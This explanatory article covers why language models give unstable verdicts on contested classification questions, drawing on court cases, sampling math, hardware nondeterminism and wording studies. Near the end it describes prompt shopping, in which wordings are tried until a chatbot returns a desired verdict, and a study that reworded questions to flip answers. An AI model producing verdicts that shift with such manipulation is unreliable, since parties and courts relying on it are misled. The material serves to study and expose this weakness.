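# Prompt Sensitivity and Sampling Variance When AI Answers Contested Classification Questions

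## What a contested classification question is and how a model answers it

A contested classification question asks whether a case falls under a category when the facts are undisputed but competent people disagree about the label. Is a given post hate speech? Does sinking a trampoline into a garden count as landscaping? People now put such questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and treat the reply as a verdict, such as "yes" or "no". That verdict can flip, meaning it changes although nothing relevant to the question has changed. Sampling variance is variation among verdicts when one model gets the identical prompt repeatedly. Prompt sensitivity is variation caused by changes to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as an equivalent wording or a different order of options.

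Two American court cases from 2024 illustrate what can depend on a label, and one judge asked chatbots about meaning in both.

### Two labels in court

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, converted a family's trampoline into a ground-level one. He dug a pit, laid drainage, built retaining walls of concrete block, capped them with wood and lowered the assembled trampoline in. A few years later, a girl's father sued the family, alleging that she had fallen off the trampoline and struck her face on the wooden board around it. He later added Snell as a defendant. Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered only injuries arising from the activity on its schedule, "Insured performs landscaping", and did not define "landscaping". According to Branch (2024) in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the trial court used the "common, everyday meaning" of landscaping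 and held that installing a trampoline fell outside it.

On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell had ticked "No" when his insurance application asked whether he did any construction of recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Judge Kevin Newsom had already spent hours on "landscaping" before he saw that the application could decide the case, and in a separate opinion he described what he tried after dictionaries didn't resolve the question. His clerk asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. They then asked it, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT's reply began with "Yes". Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, replied that it depends on the definition, gave "yes" for a broad one and "no" for a narrower one, and ended with "There is no right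 or wrong answer."

Newsom took both replies to indicate that the work "just might be" landscaping. *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critique of this use of chatbots by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, reports that both answered yes. Bard's full reply doesn't commit to either side, so a reader has some discretion over which verdict to take from a reply, even before anyone repeats or rewords the question.

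In the other case, Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes at a convenience store, waited for the cashier to open the register and pointed a handgun at him. The cashier handed over the cash and $40 worth of stamps, and Deleon left after about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines add two offence levels to a robbery "if any person was physically restrained" to help carry it out. *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024) upheld the increase because the court's earlier decisions applied it whenever a robber leaves the victim "no alternative but compliance". But all three judges on the panel wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that those decisions were mistaken.

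Newsom asked three chatbots, ten times each, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He pointed out that he was asking for a definition, not a verdict on Deleon. The thirty replies varied in phrasing and length but repeatedly referred to bodily force, devices or barriers, and he came to think that this much variation was to be expected.

### Why competent people disagree

The word "landscaping" has a vague boundary. Planting a hedge clearly counts and rewiring a kitchen clearly doesn't, but ordinary usage doesn't settle where landscaping ends. Newsom looked for a criterion, but each one he considered excluded too much. Requiring an improvement to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, which seemed wrong to him. Requiring it to serve an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done himself and thought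 of as landscaping. Further facts about Snell's pit would not have helped, because the parties already knew what he had built.

An ambiguous term causes a different kind of disagreement, because it has separate meanings and the question does not specify which one applies. Newsom's example is "toboggan", which can mean a long flat-bottomed sled or, chiefly in the American South and Midland, a stocking cap. Two people may disagree about whether a toboggan is clothing, then agree once each says which object they mean. That kind of clarification does not remove vagueness. When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, the reply covered only the sled, so an answer to an ambiguous question can depend on a choice of meaning that the reply never mentions.

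Much of the dispute in Deleon's case was about the purpose of the category. In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum treated the two extra levels as a response to a further harm, because tying up a victim is invasive and dangerous in a different way from robbing them at gunpoint. Under the court's precedents, the test was instead whether the robber secured compliance and kept the victim from leaving, which a pointed gun does about as well as a rope. Deleon objected that this reading would add two levels to virtually every armed robbery. Even someone who knows exactly what happened in the store and how every dictionary defines the words has to choose between these purposes before applying the label.

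The federal appeals courts had split roughly evenly on the point. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 832*, in force since November 1, 2025, resolved the split for robbery by striking the words "physically restrained" and requiring that physical contact or confinement restrict the victim's movement. It also put pointing a gun at a specific victim under a separate six-level increase. Before the amendment, the same conduct had brought total increases of five to eight levels, depending on the court. The Commission said it made the change for uniformity, which is a good reason to choose a rule but isn't evidence of what the old words meant.

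Real disputes tend to mix these causes. "Physically restrained," for example, is vague at the edges and also has a disputed purpose. All such disputes differ from questions with a known answer, such as whether Snell ticked the "No" box, which is a matter of record. If a model has the form in front of it and answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, one answer is wrong, and anyone can check the form to see which. There is no similar way to check whether the trampoline counts as landscaping. Capable people defend each answer, so a flip shows only that something other than the question's content determined the model's answer. The Eleventh Circuit in effect replaced the contested question with one that had a known answer, but a person who asks a chatbot about landscaping usually has no such form to consult.

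### From prompt to verdict

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model takes all the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

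P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein found that, for the prompt "have a nice", an older OpenAI model assigned a probability of 47.7% to "day", 9.8% to "weekend" and 2.7% to "evening".

The software around the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable. Sampling draws a pseudo-random number and selects each token in proportion to its probability, so "weekend" would follow "have a nice" about one time in ten. Temperature controls how often sampling picks a less probable token. In a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens and fixed logits, the leading token has a probability of 0.64 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Software that accepts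 a setting of exactly zero usually treats it as a special case, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives 0.3 as an example of a low temperature and 1 as a high one. Users of an ordinary chat window may have no access to the setting. Newsom found no temperature setting in the free versions, and his clerk had to use a paid OpenAI interface to run the question at zero.

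The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text. This repeats until the reply ends.

The simplest case is a yes-or-no verdict, which can be limited to a single token. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompting from the bench* with 138 hypothetical coverage disputes based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a GPS unit damaged inside a car is a car "accessory". Their basic prompt ended with "yes or no?" and the cue "Final answer is:". They read the verdict from the probabilities of the next token, adding together those of variants such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES".

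If only "yes" and "no" are in play, the softmax has two terms. Let d stand for the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_yes / T) leaves

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

The quantity d is the margin. When it is zero, the two verdicts are equally likely at any temperature. Otherwise, its sign determines which verdict is favoured, and the temperature affects only how often the model gives the other one. Many commercial services return log-probabilities instead of logits, but the margin is the same with either. The two differ by a constant that is the same for every token, as *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and this constant cancels when one token's value is subtracted from the other's. A single query is therefore enough to find the margin, provided that the service returns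 log-probabilities for both tokens. The OpenAI interfaces in that study returned them only for the top twenty tokens.

### The same nudge in a clear case and a borderline one

Suppose a model at T = 1 answers "yes" with probability 0.95 in a clear case and 0.55 in a borderline one. The margins are then about 2.94 and 0.20. Now suppose an incidental feature of the prompt, such as the choice of a synonym, lowers both margins by 0.5.

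| Case | Margin | P(yes) at T = 1 | P(yes) at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Clear, margin lowered by 0.5 | 2.44 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Borderline | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Borderline, margin lowered by 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The nudge is the same size in both cases and divides the odds in favour of "yes" by about 1.65. In the clear case, odds of 19 to 1 become 11.5 to 1, and "yes" is still strongly favoured. In the borderline case, odds of 1.22 to 1 become 0.74 to 1, so the favoured verdict changes to "no". The model need not be more erratic about hard cases to produce this difference, because small influences act on every answer and become visible where the margin is close to zero.

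The last column shows that lowering the temperature reduces sampling variance but makes the effect of the prompt's wording more abrupt. At T = 0.1, the borderline case looks fairly settled under either version of the prompt, with 88% "yes" under one and 95% "no" under the other. With greedy decoding, the answer would always be "yes" under the first and always "no" under the second. Someone who ran only one version, however many times, would see consistent answers and no sign that a synonym could reverse them.

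The formula describes a verdict that comes straight after the prompt. Often the model writes some reasoning first, and the margin then depends on that reasoning too, because every earlier token affects the next set of scores. A reply about the trampoline might open by defining landscaping as any change to the visible features of land, or as the planting and care of vegetation. Both definitions appear in Bard's answer, and the verdict is likely to follow from whichever one the model writes first. Suppose half of all runs open with the broad definition and reach the verdict with a margin of 3, while the other half open with the narrow one and reach it with a margin of −3. At T = 1, each run then has about a 95% chance of ending with the verdict its definition favors, but across all runs each verdict comes up half the time. A margin measured after the reasoning would not show this even split,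 because it arises earlier, when the model chooses a definition.

### Stability, accuracy, confidence and validity

Stability is the degree to which a verdict stays the same when nothing relevant to the question changes. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answer, so it applies only to questions that have one. Confidence is the degree of belief that a verdict is correct, whether a model states it in words or an observer infers it from numbers. Validity is whether the verdict measures what people take it to measure, which for Newsom was how ordinary speakers of American English use a word.

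A model's answers can be stable without being valid. Grimmelman and colleagues call the lack of stability the reliability gap and the lack of validity the epistemic gap. They imagine a survey that asks buyers of breakfast cereal for the surface temperature of the sun. With a large enough sample, the result would be highly repeatable, but the survey would still be a poor way to learn the sun's temperature.

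Confidence is the easiest of the four to misread, because a probability of 0.95 looks like 95% confidence. A token probability describes what the model is likely to generate. Purushothama and colleagues don't treat it as the chance of being correct, because they don't consider current models sufficiently calibrated. One of their scenarios shows how much the two can differ. A sculptor fills her upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, which corresponds to a margin of about 2.5 if the two verdicts share all the probability. That margin is as large as the one for the clear case in the table, but 17% of the people who judged the same scenario said that she was covered.

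## Different verdicts from the same prompt

Identical prompts can produce opposite verdicts because chat software picks tokens partly at random and because the computers running the model don't always calculate the same scores for the same text. The random picks usually cause more of the variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced distinct replies in about 24% of runs at temperature 0 and in almost every run at 0.7. Those figures include any difference in the text, and many differences would leave a verdict unchanged.

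### An early word can steer the verdict

Newsom asked ChatGPT to define "landscaping" and then, in the same conversation, whether the trampoline qualified. It answered "yes". Grimmelman and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same two questions, and it replied that an in-ground trampoline "is not typically considered landscaping".

A single rerun can't show that chance caused the difference, since OpenAI may have changed the model between the two conversations. Grimmelman and colleagues therefore also mapped the definitions that GPT-3.5 could have written, word by word, and calculated how likely each one was to lead to a "yes", a "no" or a non-committal answer. The definitions differed little in meaning. Yet when the list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. When the definition contained the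 phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it. The word "typically" made a "no" much less likely, while opening with "The" followed by "landscaping" in quotation marks made one more likely.

Both transcripts fit this pattern. In Newsom's, the model answered "yes" after a definition that described the land as "typically a yard, garden or outdoor space". In the rerun, it answered "no" after a definition that opened with "The ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'". Neither phrase has anything to do with trampolines, but both matter because they are part of the text the model works from when it answers the second question. Excluding non-committal answers, odds of three to one correspond to a margin of about 1.1, so a stock phrase in the definition can move a borderline case well away from an even split.

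The same thing can happen within a single sentence. Grimmelman and colleagues also tested a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. When GPT-3.5 began its answer with "the ___ filing", it was twice as likely to choose "first" as "second". When it began with "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to choose "second". The odds changed by a factor of ten, a shift of about 2.3 in the margin, although the two phrases mean the same thing in that sentence.

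For the same reason, asking again in the same chat is not a true repeat. The earlier definition and verdict are still part of the text and influence the next answer. A new run has to start in a new conversation.

### How often sampled verdicts change

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how well models agree with themselves when they grade text. They ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompts and settings. In the simplest task, the model labeled a summary of a news article as factually consistent or inconsistent with the article. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Simple percentages can mislead because, if one label applies 95% of the time, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will still agree on about 90%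 of items.

| Model | Agreement among three runs (alpha) | Accuracy of a single run, with standard deviation | Accuracy with sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 79.2% |

Accuracy here means agreement with human labels, averaged over the two categories so that the more common one doesn't dominate. None of the models reached 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. They did worse when they had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

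Turning sampling off made each model's output identical across runs but lowered agreement with the human labels by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier interpret this as a trade-off between consistency and performance. However, none of the drops is larger than about one standard deviation of the single-run results, so it is safer to conclude that removing the randomness didn't improve the labels. Taking a majority vote over the three sampled runs did improve them.

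Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, found much steadier verdicts in a task closer to a contested classification question. Their models labelled statements on subjects such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy as arguments for or against a position, with "no argument" as a third option in one of the two datasets. They ran identical prompts three times at a temperature of 0.6. For models larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was typically above 0.8. They suggest that stronger models more often "know" the answer and guess less. They left GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in the study, out of the repeated runs because of its cost.

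A model can guess on a fifth of the items it classifies and still have very good agreement between runs, with a kappa of 0.8. Suppose it sorts items into two equally common categories. For 80% of the items, it gives each one the same verdict in every run, and for the other 20% it chooses at random. Two runs will agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 90% of the total. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The items with unstable verdicts would tend to be the ones people argue about.

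Averages hide individual changes in other tasks too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write software test cases for 43 requirements three times with the same prompt. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Why verdicts still vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should produce the same reply, replies often differ because the scores vary slightly. A model computes the scores from very long sums, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits at each step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, illustrates this with a machine that keeps three digits. When it adds 1,230 and 23.4, it stores 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

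The order of the additions determines what the rounding discards. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

The order of addition changes because servers handle requests in batches. The routines that compute the sums divide the work differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of someone's scores, even though none of their text gets into that person's prompt. A different type of graphics processor (GPU) or software version can also change the rounding. Another common explanation is that a GPU does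 many calculations at once and adds up the results as they finish, but Thinking Machines found that this is mostly not what happens when a language model runs. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit.

These tiny differences change a reply only where two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so replies that differ at one token can differ more as they continue, just as they do after a random choice.

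The remedy is to make the routines "batch-invariant", so that they add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of the two batch-invariant versions.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran four models on several types of GPU from Nvidia and Huawei, and varied the other questions in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 fluctuated noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 fluctuated much less. The fluctuations were similar in size for all the models.

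The formula for a two-way verdict predicts the difference in fluctuations between middling probabilities and those near 0 or 1. At temperature 1, a small disturbance to the margin changes P(yes) by about P(1 − P) times the disturbance. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so rounding noise, like other small influences, has much less effect on a clear case. The formula also predicts larger fluctuations at 0.5 than at 0.1 or 0.9, but Fu and colleagues found them fairly even across that range.

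Longer replies give rounding more chances to change the verdict. At temperature 0, rounding can flip a one-token verdict only if the options are so nearly tied that the rounding error exceeds the margin between them. If the model reasons first, its reply can fork at any token where the leading candidates are nearly tied. If the chance of a fork were one in a thousand at each token, the chance of at least one in a 500-token analysis would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Most forks would presumably change only the phrasing, but the trampoline definitions show that phrasing can be enough to change the verdict.

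### Five hundred split appeals

The most direct test of this on disputed questions comes from law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge on the panel dissented, so each came with a written opinion arguing that the losing side should have won. They left out very short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to condense. They also left out federal lawsuits based on state law, because the law differs from state to state.

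OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each case into five paragraphs, three stating the facts and two giving the best arguments for each side. It was instructed to make the arguments equally strong and not to hint at the outcome. o1 also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each prompt included the question of which party should prevail and an instruction to think step by step. The tested model then summarized its conclusion in response to a second prompt, so that there was a single clear verdict to record.

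Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent each of 500 questions to three models 20 times per model, with the temperature at 0 and the other available settings chosen to reduce randomness. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 verdicts were not unanimous. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 53 questions (10.6%), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0%) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4%). The true figures are probably higher, since 20 runs will miss some rare minority verdicts.

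A question counts as unstable if even one run gives a different verdict from the rest, so these percentages don't measure how evenly the verdicts were divided. The majority share measures this as the proportion of answers that give the most frequent verdict. If 14 answers favor one party and six favor the other, the majority share is 70%. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had a majority share just under 100%. Claude 3.5 was unstable far less often, but its unstable questions did not cluster near 100% in this way.

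The models were unstable on largely different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, though about 11.5 would be expected if instability were independent across models. The correlations between the models' majority shares ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that most of the instability is specific to the model. The other questions were not necessarily easy, since every one had divided a panel of judges. At temperature 0, rounding noise can change a model's answer only on questions where the model is close to a tie, and those questions can differ between models.

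The gap between Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could reflect larger margins, shorter analyses or servers whose batches vary less. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' systems to tell which, so a lower rate at temperature 0 is weak evidence that a model favors one answer more strongly on hard questions.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers "simply weighed arguments or interests differently in different runs". One of the 24 questions concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary to serve the state's interest. The opposing rulings differed on whether the restriction met this standard. Someone who saw only one of those answers would see a competent argument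 and no reason to suspect that another run would argue the opposite.

The verdicts also predicted the courts' decisions poorly. GPT-4o picked the actual winner 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. Each pair of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, well above their agreement with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, as one explanation, that the short summaries favoured one side in a way the full case did not.

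They also sent 50 of the questions to o1, which reasons at length before answering and whose temperature is fixed at 1. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. That is probably lower than GPT-4o's rate, even though GPT-4o ran at temperature 0. Steadier verdicts are evidently possible without a low temperature setting, although the study could not establish whether the longer reasoning was responsible.

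These rates come from cases selected for disagreement and then rewritten to balance the two sides, so they would overstate how unstable answers to legal questions are in general. The models are also all out of date, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2026. Pietroń and colleagues found steadier results, but they used different models and an easier task.

### What providers let users control

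Several newer commercial models no longer offer temperature 0. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message from GPT-5 mini stating that only the default temperature of 1 is supported. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. Researchers who use the default settings may not know what they are. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 identical requests to each of six commercial models on September 1, 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and had to record their default sampling settings as unknown.

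Some OpenAI models accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens each time. The seed doesn't control rounding, and OpenAI promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs in *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*. Replies also carry a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI updates the model or the machines that run it, so a user who sees two different fingerprints can tell that the runs were made under different conditions. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware have more control because they can set the temperature and use batch-invariant routines, such as those Thinking Machines released.

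### Why identical answers do not settle a borderline case

Even perfect repeatability would leave the underlying problem in place. Take the borderline case from the earlier example, with a margin of 0.2 in favour of "yes", and the clear one, with a margin of 2.94. If the verdict is a single token, the formula gives these proportions of "yes":

| Temperature | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
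| 1 | 55% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The margins are the same in every row, so lowering the temperature only hides how weak the preference is. Anyone who repeats the borderline question at temperature 1 will soon see both verdicts. At temperature 0, the borderline case looks the same as the clear one, apart from any rounding noise, so twenty unanimous answers could come from a margin of 3 or of 0.03.

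Splits at different temperatures are not directly comparable. For example, a 73/27 split at temperature 0.2 and a 55/45 split at temperature 1 come from the same margin. For a one-token verdict, the margin is the temperature multiplied by the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 73 to 27 have a logarithm of about 1, and multiplying by 0.2 gives a margin of 0.2. At temperature 0 there are no odds to use, so the margin has to come from the log-probabilities, if the service provides them.

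When the model reasons before it answers, temperature 0 can produce the verdict that is less common at temperature 1. Suppose a reply about the trampoline can open with one of three definitions. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to "yes", while the other two have 30% each and always lead to "no". At temperature 1, 60% of runs end in "no". At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable opening, so every run ends in "yes". Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, without adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to each verdict.

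Fixing the seed has a similar drawback. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody matter by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Fixing the seed is like tossing the coin once and reusing the result whenever the same case comes up. The parties would get a consistent answer, but if the model's answers split 55/45, nearly half of all seeds would give the opposite answer just as consistently.

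## Different verdicts from different wordings

Even when the temperature and seed are fixed, the same question can be phrased in different ways. Four kinds of change to the prompt should not affect the verdict. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the question the same, such as replacing "installing" a trampoline with "putting in" one. Negation reverses the claim, so a model that answered "yes" to the original should now answer "no". Agreement framing asks whether the model agrees with a statement instead of whether the statement is true. Formatting changes affect only the layout, such as spacing, capital letters, or whether the options are numbered or lettered.

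### Nine forms of one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested several of these changes on 138 insurance scenarios. They kept the text of each scenario constant and worded the question at the end in nine ways. In their version of the landscaping dispute, a contractor called John has installed the trampoline, and the question is whether his insurance covers him. They gave every scenario to 15 models, which produced 2,070 sets of nine verdicts.

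In each set, one verdict was in the majority and the other, if it appeared, was in the minority. The last column below gives the proportion of sets in which each form produced the minority verdict, calculated from the study's counts.

| Form of the question | Reply that means "covered" | Minority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
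| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Lettered options, "not covered" first | B | 24% |
| Lettered options, "covered" first | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

Only nine of the 2,070 sets were unanimous, and five of those came from GPT-4. Nine tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 256 attempts, so coin tossing would have produced about eight unanimous sets.

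The models were not answering at random, however. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama, with one billion parameters, replied "covered" to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Across the nine forms of the question, its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the scenarios, a more even split than coin tossing would usually give. A model that always replied "yes" or "A" would split five to four every time, because those replies mean "covered" in five of the forms and "not covered" in the other four. Flips of this kind show that the model tends to answer "yes", but they don't show where it draws the boundary of "landscaping".

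Other models behaved similarly. When asked the plain question, three of the 15 gave the same verdict on every scenario, and six gave the same verdict on at least 127. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. A test that used only the plain question would have made them look stable.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than the other models. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios, and in 63 scenarios its verdict differed under only one form. Its average majority share was 82%, compared with 68% for all 15 models, which is only slightly above the 64% that coin tossing would give. The double negative, "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", moved GPT-4's probabilities furthest from those for the plain question. People also find this form hard to follow.

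The awkward wordings do not explain all of the inconsistency. When Purushothama and colleagues removed the four that most often produced minority verdicts, verdicts were unanimous across the remaining five for 33% of items. Coin tossing would give 6%, but two-thirds of items still received both verdicts. Even the mild change from "Is John covered?" to "Do you agree that John is covered?" raised the rate of minority verdicts from 9% to 24%. Asking the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, to agree that John was not covered, rather than that he was, changed the proportion of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not reduce this shift, which was 46 points in the tuned version.

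These figures come mostly from models that few people would consult today. Apart from GPT-4, all had at most 70 billion parameters and little or no training after the initial stage. Newsom had argued for consulting chatbots because they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary English, and the researchers deliberately chose such models to test whether that learning is enough. The results are good evidence that it isn't, but weak evidence about heavily trained commercial models. The researchers also forced an immediate one-token answer, and all the scenarios concerned insurance.

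### Two thousand paraphrases

Real users are more likely to tell the story in their own words than to ask whether a chatbot disagrees that someone is not covered. Jonathan Choi tested that kind of variation in wording in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), which Purushothama and colleagues describe. He took five contract scenarios from an earlier article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had proposed using language models to interpret contracts. Their article used 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 for each scenario, rewording the facts, the question and the disputed term. He then measured how a model divided its probability between the two possible answers. The split varied considerably with the wording, whichever models, training methods or ways of processing the output he used.

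*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber et al., 2025) describes the result as ChatGPT giving "different answers every time", which is impossible with 2,000 paraphrases and only two possible answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which is more sympathetic to legal uses of AI, objects that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changes.

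The objection matters because a question whose margin varies more across paraphrases can still have fewer flipped verdicts. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve across paraphrases, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on one question, and a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on another.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 2 | 0.1 |
| Range of P(yes) for about 95% of paraphrases | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.43 to 0.62 |
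| Paraphrases that favour "no" | 2% | 31% |

The verdict is far more stable for the question with the wider spread, even though that question looks worse on a chart of probabilities. Choi's finding therefore establishes that wording changes the models' probabilities on these five questions, but not how often a lawyer who chose a different wording would have received the opposite answer.

Even a 2% flip rate can matter if someone goes looking for flips. A check of 20 random paraphrases would find no reversals about two times in three, but a party who tried 200 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. This is prompt shopping, which means trying wordings, models or settings until one gives the desired verdict and reporting only that one. Arbel and Hoffman have argued that the method need not be perfectly accurate if it resists misuse better than the alternatives do, so their case is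 weaker if the method is easy to manipulate. Waldon and colleagues (2025) showed how easy manipulation can be by making subtle changes to the two questions that Newsom had put to chatbots until they got contrary answers. Because they searched for wordings that worked, their result shows that such wordings exist but not how common they are.

Kieffaber et al. accept Choi's criticism of language models but offer their own product, a classifier called Arbitrus, as the solution. They report that it gave the same answer to every variant in a smaller version of Choi's test, and they propose consistency as the defining test of whether someone is qualified to judge. But a program that replied "covered" to everything would pass that test perfectly, so consistency alone can't show that a judge is qualified.

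### Why wording moves the answer

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) looked for a cause of prompt sensitivity inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The final hidden state determines the scores for the next token, so if two wordings of a question produced the same final hidden state, the model would give them the same verdict.

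Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer. When they are close together, the difference in the log-probability of an answer token y has an approximate upper limit:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. A rewording can therefore change the margin by at most the sum of the limits for "yes" and "no". The verdict flips only if the rewording shifts the margin toward the other answer by more than the original margin.

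Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and tracked the hidden states through the layers. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, the states for prompts with the same meaning started almost together and ended about 70 units apart. The response factor fell in the later layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the upper limit rose. By contrast, an image classifier moved its representations of pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu also found that the template typically influenced the scores more than the question did.

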